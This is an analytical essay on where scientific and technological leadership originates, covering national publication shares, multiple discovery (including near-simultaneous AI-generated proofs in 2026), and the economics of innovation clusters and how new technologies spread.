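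Yuasa's five cases, of which only four are complete, are too few to establish a regular cycle. The completed periods lasted between 60 and 110 years, so an American period ending anywhere between 1980 and 2030 would fit the pattern. Successive periods began 120, 110, 40 and 110 years apart, which is not very regular either. Any list of past leaders will look like a succession, whatever the reasons for each change.

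Researchers have still tried to find a common cause. Zhao and Jiang estimated the age at which scientists are most likely to make discoveries, and related a country's achievements to the number and ages of its scientists. On this view, a country could decline because its successful scientists grow old without enough young ones to replace them. This doesn't explain why the young scientists were in one particular country next. Shi and Gong (2012) object that Yuasa's sequence describes changes in the social conditions around science rather than the development of science itself. That objection matters little for the question of where change starts, because social conditions may be what makes one place lead.

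### Cardwell's law

Donald Cardwell, a British historian of technology, noticed a similar pattern in invention. Human Progress' *Cardwell’s Cage and How to Break Free* quotes his observation that "no nation has been very creative for more than an historically short period." The economic historian Joel Mokyr named this Cardwell's law and tried to explain it.

Mokyr (1994) argues in *Cardwell Law and the Political-Economy of Technological-Progress* that people who expect to lose from an innovation press the government to ban or restrict it. A new machine can make a weaver's skill or a mill owner's equipment worthless. The likely losers know who they are and have a strong reason to organise, whereas those who would benefit are often scattered, and some are not born yet. Successful innovators also acquire skills and equipment to protect, so resistance can grow with success. In *Technological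 Inertia in Economic History*, Mokyr compares this with biological evolution and argues that societies often pass over useful innovations because of resistance.

Competition between states can offset this. SKMurphy's *Joel Mokyr on Creative Forces and Cardwell’s Law* (2012) quotes Mokyr's argument that large closed empires such as China, Russia and the Ottoman state could not stay creative for long. In Western Europe, a ruler who blocked an invention risked a rival adopting it, and badly treated inventors could leave. According to the traditional story, for example, Elizabeth I refused William Lee a patent for the knitting machine he invented in England in 1589 because she feared for the livelihoods of hand knitters. Lee took his machines to France, where Henry IV supported him. That support ended after Henry's death, and Lee's brother brought most of the machines back to England, where the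 industry eventually grew.

This kind of competition keeps a group of countries creative without protecting any one of them. If one state blocks a technology, its neighbour may take the lead, which would produce a sequence much like Yuasa's. In Forethought's scenario, one country comes to produce nearly all the world's output. That country would have no serious rival, so by Mokyr's argument it would lose one of the main pressures that stop people from blocking new technology. But by then its lead might be too large for other countries to benefit.

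Cardwell's law is hard to test because "historically short" could mean thirty years or two hundred. Chance alone would also produce some decline. If many countries compete and luck plays a part, the leading country has probably been lucky, and it will probably do less well later even if nobody resists innovation. A country's share can also fall without its scientists becoming less creative. German scientists were still making major discoveries in the 1920s, after Yuasa's German period had ended and before the Nazi government expelled many of them, but the United States had grown faster.

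### China passes the United States

*The Geography of Science* (Nagaraj and Yao, 2026) provides the best recent evidence on national shares. It counts papers rather than famous achievements, covering 44 million publications from 1980 to 2022. It locates each paper by the institutions where its authors worked, so a Chinese chemist's work at Stanford counts towards the American total. This is the right method for finding where research happens, though it gives little information about where the researchers trained.

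The table shows how the two countries' shares changed. Top journals are the highest-ranking 5%. The American figures for these journals come from the Washington think tank ITIF's summary of the paper (2026).

| Share of world publications | 1980 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| United States, all journals | 40% | 15% |
| China, all journals | near zero | 32% |
| United States, top journals | 60% | about 25% |
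| China, top journals | near zero | over 35% |

If Yuasa's rule applied to papers, China would now be the world's scientific centre on either measure. The change was quick, since China ranked only fifth in 2004, behind the United States, Japan, Britain and Germany, according to *The Emergence of China as a Leading Nation in Science*.

Part of the rise comes from having more researchers, but Nagaraj and Yao find that each researcher also publishes more than before. NBER's *China's Rise in Global Research* (2026), a summary of the study, adds that China had 18% of the researchers in the sample in 2022. They produced 32% of the publications, nearly 1.8 times the world average per person. Joint work with foreigners does not explain the trend, because the results look similar without papers with authors in more than one region.

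The lead varies a lot by field. Nagaraj and Yao also identified "breakthrough" publications, and China produced more than 60% of these in materials engineering, communications engineering and physical chemistry. The United States still leads in biomedical and health sciences, including biochemistry. Other middle- and low-income countries together lead in agriculture, veterinary science and food science. The next big change in medicine may therefore start in a different country from the next big change in batteries.

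Chinese research has spread abroad less than its volume would suggest. Between 58% and 68% of citations to Chinese papers come from other Chinese papers, and this holds even for breakthroughs. If researchers everywhere cited Chinese work equally often, the figure would be close to China's share of all papers, about 32%. Other regions get a much larger share of their citations from abroad.

There are several possible reasons. Foreign scientists may overlook good Chinese work, or Chinese scientists may concentrate on subjects that few foreigners study. Chinese scientists may also cite colleagues at home to help their careers. If foreigners are overlooking good work, China's influence will probably grow as they notice it. If career incentives are the main reason, citation counts make Chinese research look more influential than it is.

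Other measures also show that China has risen, but not that it leads in everything. Semafor's *China increasingly leads US in global research* (2025) reports that China passed the United States in 2023 in a *Nature* ranking of countries by their contribution to high-quality science, and that its lead grew greatly in 2024. The ranking is a useful check, but it also counts papers, so it has many of the same weaknesses.

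*Shifting power asymmetries in scientific teams reveal China's rising leadership* (2025) looks instead at who leads the teams when American and Chinese scientists work together. Researchers at Chinese institutions made up 30% of the team leaders in 2010 and 45% in 2023, a large increase but still slightly short of half.

National totals also don't show how much of the work is done in a few cities. *Finding stars* (Rodríguez-Pose, Xiang and Lee, 2025) maps 200,000 of the world's leading scientists across 3,635 cities. New York, Boston, London and the San Francisco Bay Area had 12% of them between 2019 and 2023. Beijing entered the top ten, but no Chinese city was in the top four. Scientific reputations take years to build, so a map of star scientists partly shows where science was strongest a decade or two ago.

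### What a count of papers leaves out

*Global science and national comparisons* points out that databases of papers exclude large parts of knowledge. Companies often keep their best methods secret, and much engineering skill never appears in print. ASML's ability to build machines for printing chips is worth far more than its published papers suggest. Similarly, counts of AI researchers do not show which company has the best model.

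In 2022, when the United States produced 15% of the world's papers, a company in San Francisco released ChatGPT. Anyone predicting the technology's origin from total publications would have chosen the wrong country. Counts for a single field might be a better guide, but a new technology often draws on several fields, and the people who make it work may publish very little.

Publication totals are still good evidence that research capacity has spread well beyond the countries that dominated research in 1980. They are much weaker evidence about which country leads in a particular technology, and they don't show that the leader's rivals would be helpless without it.

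### Would someone else have found it?

A country might make most discoveries without being indispensable, if others would soon have made the same ones. Ogburn and Thomas (1922), in *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, listed 148 discoveries and inventions that two or more people had made independently at about the same time. They concluded that an invention becomes inevitable once its preconditions exist, whoever makes it first.

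Ogburn and Thomas's cases date from 1420 to 1901, according to Kelly (2010) in *Convergence*. Five men claimed to have invented the steamboat, and at least six claimed the electric railway. Ogburn and Thomas asked, "Given the railroad and electric motors, is not the electric railroad inevitable?"

The sociologist Robert Merton (1963) noted that people had been pointing out simultaneous discoveries for a century and a half, so the idea of multiple discovery had itself been discovered many times. He argued that multiple discoveries are the normal case. As the historian Brooke explains, Merton saw a single discovery as a multiple one that somebody had cut short. Once a result appears in print, others close to it usually stop, and nobody records that they would have succeeded. Merton took scientists' anxiety about being first as evidence that they knew others were close behind.

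A list like Ogburn and Thomas's can't show how common multiple discovery is. It has 148 cases from nearly five centuries, or about one every three years, and no matching count of discoveries that only one person made. The count also depends on how broadly one defines an invention. "The steamboat" covers several boats with different engines, some of which worked much better than others. *Multiple Discovery* (2026) reports the criticism that the theory doesn't explain single discoveries and barely addresses creativity, education or the skill of recognising a lucky result.

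A simple model supports Merton's answer on single discoveries. Suppose that in a given period many people work on every possible discovery, each person has a small chance of success, and each discovery has one finder on average. The number of finders then follows a Poisson distribution, in which the chance of exactly *k* finders is 1/(*e* × *k*!), where *e* is about 2.718. About 37% of the discoveries would have no finder, 37% would have one, and 26% would have two or more. Single discoveries would be common even if no scientist were special. But people would also miss more than a third of the possible discoveries, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that inventions are inevitable.

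Li, Lin and Wu (2025), in *Is Science Inevitable?*, tested the theory on more than 40 million journal articles. When a paper makes an older one obsolete, later researchers cite the new paper instead of the old one. Li and colleagues counted a multiple discovery wherever several papers had independently displaced the same older paper. They found that breakthroughs are usually multiple discoveries, as Merton thought. But the Poisson model fitted badly, because a few discoveries had far more finders than it predicts.

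This method gives much better evidence than a list of famous examples, but two papers can replace the same predecessor without containing the same idea, just as trains and steamships both replaced some canal traffic. The poor fit also suggests that the number of groups close to a discovery varies widely, perhaps from dozens to just one.

Multiple discovery weakens the claim that any one place is indispensable because it suggests that losing a place would usually delay a discovery rather than prevent it. If a second group was a year behind, the world would have lost about a year. How much that delay matters depends on how fast everything else is moving. The argument also depends on the second group being in a different country. Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* gives the example of the light bulb, which Thomas Edison in the United States, Joseph Swan in Britain and Alexander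 Lodygin in Russia all claimed, so no one country was essential. But Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray, who filed for telephone patents almost simultaneously, were both working in the United States.

### The same proof twice in one city

On 26 October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each announced that an AI model had refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture that hundreds of studies had relied on. Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi had proposed it about 25 years earlier. It concerns 3-SAT, a puzzle in which one sets on–off switches to satisfy a list of rules. Trying every combination of 30 switches takes about a billion steps, and each extra switch doubles the work. The hypothesis held that the work grows exponentially with the number of switches for every method, even if some methods are faster than others. The models found a method for which the work grows more slowly than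 exponentially.

Anthropic announced its proof a few hours after OpenAI did. According to Geekweek's *Sztuczna inteligencja obaliła słynną hipotezę. Matematycy łapią się za głowy*, the two proofs were nearly identical and both dated from 16 October. Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial* reports that OpenAI checked its proof by computer the next day.

Neither company was indispensable, because without it the world would have had the result at almost the same time. But both have their headquarters in San Francisco, so the case doesn't show that anyone outside the city was close, and counting only companies would make the work look more dispersed than it was. The two firms also hire from the same small group of people and train their models on much of the same literature, which may be why the proofs were so similar.

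Near-simultaneous results may not be independent. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that its AI had shown that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can break down. Quanta Magazine reports that this came 12 hours after Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced solutions to several closely related problems. But according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026), OpenAI had started work on 1 September after its researchers heard rumours that two of the most famous open problems in mathematics had been solved. It then spent millions of dollars and used about 10,000 AI agents. A rumour that a problem has been solved can be useful even without the solution, because it gives others reason to think that working on the problem is likely to succeed.

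Both teams also relied heavily on earlier work by Diego Córdoba, a mathematician in Madrid. A count of where the final proofs came from would include only New York and San Francisco, and omit Spain's contribution.

In another case, Seyoon Ragavan, a doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and two professors in California separately solved the same open problem in quantum cryptography and submitted their papers three hours apart. The Decoder's *Two teams solved the same quantum crypto problem using GPT-5.6* reports that they took different approaches but used the same OpenAI model. A count based on authors' addresses would place the discovery on two coasts, but if the model produced most of each solution, both depended on one company.

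In an interview in The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026), Paturi said that releasing a proof does not give others equal access to the tools behind it. A mathematician in Nairobi could read and use OpenAI's refutation the day it came out, but could not use the company's internal model on the next problem.

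## Why inventors and firms cluster: mechanisms and natural experiments

Firms in the same line of work often settle close together, even though rents there are high and rivals can easily hire away their staff. They do so because people and firms tend to be more productive near others in the same field, a gain that economists call agglomeration. The English economist Alfred Marshall gave three reasons for this gain in *Principles of Economics* (1890), and economists still use them.

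Firms in a cluster can share suppliers. One knife maker can't keep a specialist in grinding wheels busy, but fifty can, so the specialist sets up nearby. Workers and employers with unusual needs also find each other more easily. A chip designer who loses a job in a town with fifty chip firms can probably find another without moving. People also learn from their neighbours. Marshall wrote that the secrets of a trade are "as it were in the air" in such towns, because when one person has a new idea, others take it up and add their own. Economists call this a knowledge spillover: knowledge passes to people who did not pay for its discovery.

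Later researchers added explanations of how a cluster produces new firms. Venture capitalists, who buy shares in young companies, prefer to fund firms they can visit. Engineers who leave an employer to found their own company, called a spin-off, usually stay in the area and hire former colleagues. Engineers who change jobs take know-how with them, which spreads ideas quickly but gives employers less reason to pay for research that a rival may soon have.

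For a country that is behind, it matters which of these mechanisms is strongest. It can import specialised parts, but if people learn mainly by working side by side, it will learn late unless it can recruit people who already have the knowledge.

### How a small lead grows

A simple model shows how a cluster's growth can lead to more growth. Suppose engineers can work in either of two towns. In a town with *n* thousand engineers, each produces and earns 3*n* thousand dollars a year more than an isolated engineer. Each also loses 0.1*n*² thousand dollars a year to higher rents and slower traffic.

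| Engineers in the town | Gain from neighbours | Cost of rent and congestion | Net gain per engineer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | $15,000 | $2,500 | $12,500 |
| 10,000 | $30,000 | $10,000 | $20,000 |
| 15,000 | $45,000 | $22,500 | $22,500 |
| 20,000 | $60,000 | $40,000 | $20,000 |
| 25,000 | $75,000 | $62,500 | $12,500 |

If town A starts with 10,000 engineers and town B with 5,000, newcomers choose A because they are $7,500 a year better off there. Until A reaches 15,000, each newcomer makes it more attractive to the next. After that, costs rise faster than productivity, but A is still the better choice until it has 25,000 engineers. If people rarely move once they have settled, newcomers then start choosing B.

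The model explains why a cluster lasts, but not why it is in A. If B had started with the 10,000 engineers, B would have become the centre. A subsidy of just over $7,500 a year would have drawn the first newcomers to B, so a follower can pay to break the pattern. Because costs eventually rise to match the gains, the model also predicts that a large industry will have several clusters, which could be in different countries.

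### Silicon Valley

William Shockley led the Bell Labs group that invented the transistor in New Jersey. In 1956 he opened his own semiconductor laboratory in Mountain View, California, near where he had grown up and where his mother still lived. He recruited talented young scientists but managed them badly, and in 1957 eight of them left to found Fairchild Semiconductor with money from a New York camera company. Fairchild soon developed a practical way to make integrated circuits, which put many components on one piece of silicon.

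Fairchild's employees then left to run or found other firms. Charles Sporck took over National Semiconductor in 1967 and moved its headquarters to the valley. Robert Noyce and Gordon Moore founded Intel in 1968, and Jerry Sanders and several colleagues founded AMD the next year. Eugene Kleiner, another of the eight, helped start one of the area's best-known venture capital firms.

The economist Steven Klepper (2007) lists the usual explanations for this success. The area already had electronics firms such as Hewlett-Packard and Varian. Stanford University had an ambitious dean of engineering, Frederick Terman. Venture capitalists moved in, and the local culture favoured small, specialised firms with little hierarchy.

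AnnaLee Saxenian made the best-known case for culture in *Regional Advantage* (1994), which compares Silicon Valley with Route 128, a road around Boston lined with technology companies. In the 1970s both areas had many electronics firms, a leading university and heavy military funding. Firms on Route 128, such as the computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation, made most of what they needed themselves, kept their work secret and expected employees to stay. In Silicon Valley, engineers changed jobs often and discussed technical problems with friends at rival firms. Between 1975 and 1990, Silicon Valley added about 150,000 technology jobs, roughly three times as many as Route 128.

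But the two areas also made different products. Route 128 depended on minicomputers, which were the size of a cupboard, and cheap personal computers destroyed much of that market in the 1980s. With only two regions to compare, it is hard to tell how much of Route 128's trouble came from its culture and how much from its dependence on minicomputers.

The law may explain some of the difference in culture. A non-compete clause forbids an employee to join or start a rival firm for some time after leaving. Massachusetts courts enforced such clauses, while California has refused to enforce nearly all of them since 1872. The legal scholar Ronald Gilson argued in 1999 that this is why Silicon Valley engineers could move so freely between firms. California's rule predates the semiconductor industry, so the industry's success did not cause it.

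Bruce Fallick, Charles Fleischman and James Rebitzer (2006) found that college-educated men in Silicon Valley's computer industry changed employers more often than those in computer clusters outside California. Rates in California's other computer clusters were similar to Silicon Valley's, which suggests that the state's law against non-compete clauses mattered more than anything peculiar to the valley. Michigan began to allow such clauses in 1985, apparently by accident, and Matt Marx, Deborah Strumsky and Lee Fleming (2009) found that its inventors then changed employers about 8% less often relative to inventors in comparable states. So the law seems to affect how often people change employers, but it can't fully explain Silicon Valley's success, because it applies equally in Los Angeles and Fresno.

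### Inheritance from parent firms

Klepper (2009), in *The Origin and Growth of Industry Clusters*, offered a rival explanation in which firms need not benefit from being near each other. He collected data on the origins, locations and performance of every American producer of cars and of integrated circuits. He argued that the founders of a spin-off take with them much of what made their old employer good, so the best firms have the most spin-offs and the most successful ones. Since founders rarely move far, one excellent early firm can fill a region with excellent firms.

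Unlike Silicon Valley, Detroit had no university like Stanford and no venture capital industry when it became the centre of the car industry. It did have Olds Motor Works, an early leader whose people later founded other car companies. In both cars and semiconductors, spin-offs displaced most of the early leaders. Klepper lists the established eastern US companies General Electric, RCA and Raytheon among the first leading semiconductor producers, and Intel, AMD and National among the later ones.

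By contrast, Klepper (2006) found in *The Evolution of Geographic Structure in New Industries* that existing radio companies dominated television manufacturing and that the industry became less clustered over time. If being near other producers were a large advantage in itself, television makers should have gathered in one place too. But they may have had less to learn from each other than chip makers did.

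Klepper's evidence makes it hard to treat every cluster as proof of knowledge spillovers. It doesn't rule them out, because he also found that firms in Detroit and Silicon Valley had more spin-offs than their other characteristics would predict. Something about being in a cluster seems to make it easier to start a firm.

If Marshall is right, a government that wants a cluster should only need to gather enough firms and workers in one place, whoever they are. If Klepper is right, the country needs one or two of the world's best firms early on, and a science park full of average ones will achieve little. Shockley's laboratory fits Klepper's account quite well. It failed commercially but brought the founders of Fairchild to California.

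### Do inventors learn more from their neighbours?

Knowledge spillovers are hard to observe, but patents provide a partial record of them by citing the earlier patents they build on. In *Geographic Localization of Knowledge Spillovers as Evidenced by Patent Citations*, Jaffe, Trajtenberg and Henderson (1993) asked whether inventors cite patents from their own area more often than expected.

Suppose 8% of the patents that cite a Boston laser patent also come from Boston. Boston inventors may be learning from each other, or Boston may just have many laser firms. To separate these explanations, Jaffe and colleagues paired each citing patent with a control, a patent of about the same date and in the same technology class that did not cite the original. If 3% of the controls come from Boston, the five-point difference suggests local learning.

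For patents from around 1980, the citing patents were about two to six times as likely as the controls to come from the same metropolitan area as the original, even excluding companies' citations of their own patents. The effect was weaker for whole states and faded as the original patents aged. So distance seems to delay the spread of knowledge more than it prevents it.

Peter Thompson and Melanie Fox-Kean objected in 2005 that the technology classes were too broad. A single class might include both surgical lasers and laser printers. If Boston specialises in surgical lasers, its patents will cite each other more than the controls do, even if nobody learns from a neighbour. When they chose controls from much narrower subclasses, the local effect within the United States disappeared, although inventors still cited patents from their own country unusually often.

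Jaffe and colleagues replied that this method discards much of the data, because many patents have no close match in a narrow subclass, and misses any knowledge that passes between subclasses. *Knowledge spillovers and patent citations*, a later study, repeated the test for patents granted in 1976, 1986, 1996 and 2006, choosing the controls in several ways. It found that citations had become more local since the 1980s, even though the internet had made distant patents far easier to find.

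Citations are also an imperfect record of learning. Patent examiners and lawyers add many of them, sometimes for inventions the inventor had never heard of, and a conversation between inventors may leave no citation. The national effect matters most for whether a country can lead, and it remained in the strictest version of the test. Shared language, law and employers could all contribute to it. It too was a difference in citation rates, and plenty of citations still crossed borders.

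### Are inventors more productive in larger clusters?

*The Effect of High-Tech Clusters on the Productivity of Top Inventors* (Moretti, 2021) studied 109,846 American inventors. The ten largest clusters contained 69% of inventors in computer science, 77% in semiconductors and 59% in biology. By Moretti's main estimate, doubling the size of a cluster raises the number of patents each inventor files by about 5%.

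Promising inventors may choose large clusters, so higher productivity there doesn't by itself prove that clusters help. Moretti therefore studied inventors who changed cities and found that those who moved to larger clusters began to produce more. He also predicted each cluster's growth from changes in the number of inventors its firms employed in other cities, since local conditions should not affect those changes.

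Rochester, New York, was Moretti's example of a cluster that shrank. Its largest technology employer, Kodak, made photographic film and declined as digital cameras replaced film. Between 1996 and 2007, the city's cluster roughly halved in size relative to clusters elsewhere. Inventors at other Rochester companies outside photography became about a fifth less productive relative to inventors in other cities. Cluster size can't easily explain a fall that large, since Moretti's main estimate implies that halving a cluster reduces productivity by only about 5%. Kodak's decline probably hurt its neighbours in other ways too, for instance by weakening local suppliers and universities.

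In July 2026 the *American Economic Review*, which had published Moretti's study, published a critical comment on it by Michael Wiebe (2026). Wiebe found that the test of inventors who moved did not use the change in cluster size from moving. A corrected version showed no effect. He also found a programming error in the prediction from other cities. The data were not sorted by city, so the code subtracted one city's number of inventors from another's instead of comparing the same city in two years. After Wiebe fixed the error, the result based on this prediction was no longer statistically significant.

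Clusters may still affect patenting despite the null result. Wiebe notes that the data misclassify some moves, which could hide an effect. The correlation between cluster size and patenting remains, but it may exist only because better inventors choose larger clusters. Wiebe's comment does not re-examine the Rochester case.

Patents from larger clusters also seem to be worth less. In Wiebe's corrected figures, doubling a cluster's size goes with roughly 5% fewer citations per patent. One possible reason is that large companies, which tend to be in large cities, file many weak patents for use in lawsuits. In *Moretti replication published in AER*, a post about the comment, Wiebe advises readers not to let Moretti's paper change their views on clusters much.

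*Marshall meets Bartik* (Murata and Nakajima, 2026) instead used differences in state income taxes between 1977 and 2009 to predict how many top inventors (the most productive 5%) would move into each of 716 local areas each year. For example, if New Jersey raises taxes on high earners, some of its best inventors will leave, and a few will go to Minneapolis. Minneapolis then gains inventors for a reason unrelated to Minneapolis itself.

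They found that one extra top inventor led the inventors already in an area to patent about 6% more. The gain was about 4% among those who had never worked with the newcomer and had a different employer. This is some of the best evidence that knowledge passes between firms as well as within them. But the 6% estimate can't hold for the largest clusters, because it would mean that one arrival added about 260 patents a year around Santa Clara, in Silicon Valley. Even in the average area, which produced about 86 patents a year, it means about five more, which is already a lot for one arrival.

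Greenstone, Hornbeck and Moretti (2010), in *Identifying Agglomeration Spillovers*, studied factories instead of inventors. A company planning a large plant usually narrows its choice to a few counties. BMW, for example, chose Spartanburg County, South Carolina, over Omaha, Nebraska. The property journal *Site Selection* published the winners and runners-up of many such contests, so Greenstone and colleagues could compare existing factories in the winning counties with those in the runner-up counties.

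Productivity had followed similar trends in both groups before the new plants opened. Five years later, existing factories in the winning counties produced 12% more from the same labour, machines and materials than those in the losing counties. The gain was larger for factories that used similar workers and technology to the new plant, as Marshall would have expected. Greenstone and colleagues also found that labour costs rose in the winning counties, so profits grew less than productivity. The same kind of offset eventually stops town A from growing in the model.

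The runner-up county is a good comparison because it nearly won, although the company may have picked the winner because it expected that county to do well. The 12% is also an average for ordinary manufacturing, and neighbouring firms may learn different things from a new car plant than from a new research laboratory.

### From cities to countries

These studies all compare places within the United States, where people share a language and can move without a visa. They are good evidence, to varying degrees, on whether proximity helps at the margin. They don't show that a whole transformation has to start in a single place, because none of them provides evidence on what would happen without the cluster.

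Moretti estimates that the United States would have produced about 10% fewer patents in 2007 if the inventors in each field had been spread evenly across its cities. Wiebe found that correcting several errors makes the estimated loss larger, but that also giving less weight to rarely cited patents brings it down to between 12% and 24%. Both estimates assume that cluster size causes the extra patents, which is in doubt.

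Even on that assumption, a country without clusters would produce at least three quarters as much invention, by Wiebe's citation-weighted figures. The loss would be serious, but it would hardly prevent an industrial revolution. Perhaps the few most important inventions depend on concentration much more than the average patent does, but we can't tell from this calculation, because it treats a breakthrough as a patent with many citations.

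The gains to one place may be losses to another. When an inventor leaves New Jersey for Minneapolis, the studies measure what Minneapolis gains, but New Jersey may lose about as much. The success of a country's best cluster therefore doesn't show how much clustering increases the country's total output.

### The scientists whom Germany expelled

In April 1933 the new Nazi government passed a law to remove Jews and political opponents from the civil service, which included university staff. After Germany annexed Austria in 1938, it extended the dismissals to Austrian universities. Of the roughly 133,000 German Jewish émigrés who had fled by 1944, about 2,400 were academics, according to the Joint Data Center's review of *German Jewish Émigrés and US Invention* (Moser, Voena and Waldinger, 2014).

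The dismissals were a catastrophe for the people dismissed. They also created an unusually clear test of whether scientists depend on nearby colleagues, because the government chose whom to dismiss for reasons unrelated to how productive their colleagues were. The mathematics department at the University of Göttingen lost more than half its members, while some other departments lost nobody.

Waldinger (2012), in *Peer effects in science*, followed all the physicists, chemists and mathematicians at German universities from 1925 to 1938. If scientists learn a lot from colleagues in their department, those who stayed at departments that lost scientists, such as Göttingen's, should have become less productive than those in departments that lost nobody. Waldinger found no such effect, even where the lost colleagues were among the best in the world.

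An earlier version of the study offers a possible explanation. Waldinger found that professors depended heavily on good co-authors, wherever those co-authors worked, while the quality of the local department mattered a great deal for doctoral students. Established scientists could keep up with their field through letters, journals and conferences, but students had not yet built such a network. A place may therefore keep its scientific lead mainly by training the next generation, even if its senior researchers would do just as well elsewhere.

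The dismissals did lasting damage to the universities themselves. *Bombs, Brains, and Science*, an essay on another of Waldinger's papers, describes his comparison of the dismissals with the Allied bombing of university buildings. Losing 10% of its scientists reduced a department's output about four times as much as losing 10% of its buildings. The departments recovered from the bombing, but the dismissals still reduced their output decades later. Even if the remaining scientists worked as well as before, the universities had lost the work of those who left and apparently struggled to recruit equally good replacements.

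Many of the expelled chemists went to the United States. To measure their influence, Moser and colleagues compared patents by American inventors in the émigrés' research fields with those in the fields of German chemists who did not move to the United States. After 1933, American patenting rose 31% more in the émigrés' fields. NBER's *German-Jewish Émigrés and Innovation in the United States* (2014) reports that patenting in these fields stayed high into the 1950s.

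The émigrés might have been more likely to reach America if they worked in fields that were already growing there. Moser and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis using the pre-1933 fields of all the dismissed chemists, whether or not they emigrated to America, and again found a substantial increase in patenting. The extra patents came from new people the émigrés drew into these fields, not from higher productivity among American chemists already working in them. This fits Waldinger's finding that scientists matter most to those at the start of their careers.

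If some of these new people would otherwise have worked in the comparison fields, the 31% overstates the gain to American chemistry as a whole. It would still show that research in particular fields moved to where the émigrés went. People seem to be the most important part of a locus and also the easiest to move. British mechanics, for example, took their knowledge of textile machines abroad.

The United States was already a strong scientific country in 1933, and by Yuasa's count it had been the world's leading one since about 1920. The émigrés found well-equipped universities, large chemical companies and plenty of students. Their arrival probably sped up a change that had already begun. It is much less clear that the same 2,400 academics could have created a new scientific centre in a country with none of these.

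## How concentrated new technologies are at birth, and how they spread

The chemists who fled Germany took their fields of research to America within a few years. A finished technology usually spreads more slowly, because thousands of employers have to decide to adopt it and then find people who can use it. Kalyani and colleagues traced this process within the United States through the words that describe new technologies, first in patents and then in job advertisements.

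### Tracking technologies by name

The researchers started with about three million patents that American inventors applied for between 1976 and 2014, and collected two-word phrases such as "machine learning". They threw out any phrase that appeared in a large sample of English from before 1970, and kept only those that appeared in heavily cited patents. Some of the remaining 36,563 phrases described problems ("greenhouse gases") or were management jargon ("performance metrics"). To remove these, they looked up each phrase on Wikipedia, where an article about a technology tends to have a section on "applications" or "uses", while an article about a disease has one on symptoms. They also dropped technologies that never had a burst of patenting after 1976, which left 1,286.

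A technology's emergence year is when its patenting began to grow quickly. Its pioneer locations are the top urban areas that together produced at least half of the patents mentioning it in the ten years after emergence. If the top three areas had 35%, 25% and 8% of these patents, the first two would be pioneer locations. The pioneer locations for machine learning were New York, Seattle, San Jose and San Francisco. A city can help start a technology and still lose from it. Rochester was a pioneer location for digital imaging, which later destroyed Kodak's film business there.

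To find out which technologies mattered most to business, Kalyani and colleagues searched the transcripts of 321,373 calls in which company executives discussed results with investors. They counted 276 technologies, including smartphones and cloud computing, as the most economically impactful because each came up in more than 100 calls. They also searched online job advertisements from 2010 to 2019 and found 51 million that mentioned at least one of the 1,286 technologies.

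Research assistants who classified a sample of the phrases by hand agreed with the Wikipedia test only 73% of the time. But the main results barely changed when the team removed the entries that looked wrong.

### Where the technologies started

The origins of new technologies are more geographically concentrated than workers or graduates are, and the origins of the most impactful ones are even more concentrated. The table shows the share of each activity in its top five urban areas.

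| Activity | Share of the top five urban areas |
|---|---|
| All employment | 18.9% |
| College graduates | 22.5% |
| All patents | 32.4% |
| Patents mentioning a new technology | 33.3% |
| Patents mentioning one of the most impactful technologies | 42.1% |

Silicon Valley (defined here as San Jose and San Francisco) had 28.7% of the pioneer locations for the most impactful technologies, and the Northeast Corridor (New York, Boston, Philadelphia and Washington) had 27.6%, for a combined 56%. A technology with four pioneer locations counts four times in these shares.

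The 56% figure also describes only how invention is distributed within the United States. Kalyani and colleagues left out foreign inventors, who file about half of all applications at the American patent office. For example, their list includes flash memory, which a Toshiba engineer invented in Japan in the 1980s, but their method can assign it only American pioneer locations. The figure is therefore no evidence that the United States, or California, produces most of the world's important technologies.

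### Which jobs move away

In the first decade after a technology emerged, the coefficient of variation of the related jobs across urban areas, a measure of how unevenly they are spread, fell by 18.5%. If it kept falling by the same amount each year, the jobs would be perfectly evenly spread after about 54 years. This figure is an extrapolation, since the job advertisements cover only ten years. When Kalyani and colleagues compared older technologies with younger ones instead of following each one over time, the estimate for the most impactful technologies rose to 82 years.

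Perfect evenness is also a very demanding standard, since even college graduates are far from evenly spread. If the same linear trends held, it would take about 35 to 40 years, most of a working life, for jobs in a new technology to become as spread out as graduates are.

Pioneer locations kept their advantage longest in skilled work. In the year a technology emerged, they had far more of the related jobs than their size would suggest. At the estimated rates of decline, this advantage would last about 45 years in occupations where most people have a degree, but 31 years in those where few do.

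The text of the advertisements suggests why. Some jobs involve researching, developing or producing a technology, such as designing the graphics for a virtual-reality training system, while others only involve using it, such as selling cinema tickets with a tablet. Jobs that used a technology spread about two and a half times as fast as jobs that developed or produced it. The pioneer locations' advantage in research and production jobs showed no statistically clear decline, although the estimates are too imprecise to rule out a slow one.

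In a sample the team checked by hand, the computer had correctly sorted only 63% of the research and production jobs and 68% of the others. Random sorting mistakes make the two groups look more alike, so the real difference may be larger.

Job advertisements are an imperfect guide to how many people work with a technology. They list vacancies but not the jobs that a technology eliminates. Employers also stop mentioning a technology once everyone has it, so few advertisements for office work mention electricity. Use of a successful technology may therefore spread faster than the advertisements suggest, while the specialists who develop it remain easy to count.

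### Complex work and large cities

If skilled work stays put because people need specialised colleagues and suppliers nearby, the work that needs the most specialists should be the most concentrated. Balland, Jara-Figueroa and colleagues (2018), in *Complex Economic Activities Concentrate in Large Cities*, tested this in 353 American metropolitan areas. They assumed that a city's output of something is proportional to *N*^*β*, where *N* is its population and *β* is the scaling exponent. A city twice as large produces twice as much if *β* is 1, and more than twice as much if *β* is above 1.

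| Activity | Scaling exponent | Output of a city twice as large |
|---|---|---|
| Employment | 1.04 | 2.1 times |
| GDP | 1.11 | 2.2 times |
| Patents | 1.26 | 2.4 times |
| Scientific papers | 1.54 | 2.9 times |
| Patents for pipes and joints | 1.10 | 2.1 times |
| Patents for computer hardware and software | 1.57 | 3.0 times |

Balland and colleagues measured the complexity of a scientific field by the average number of authors on a paper, and that of an industry or occupation by its workers' years of education. More complex activities had higher exponents in every comparison. For patents, they treated inventions that combine newer technical categories as more complex, which makes it hard to separate complexity from novelty. Computer patents may be concentrated because they need many specialists, or just because computing is young.

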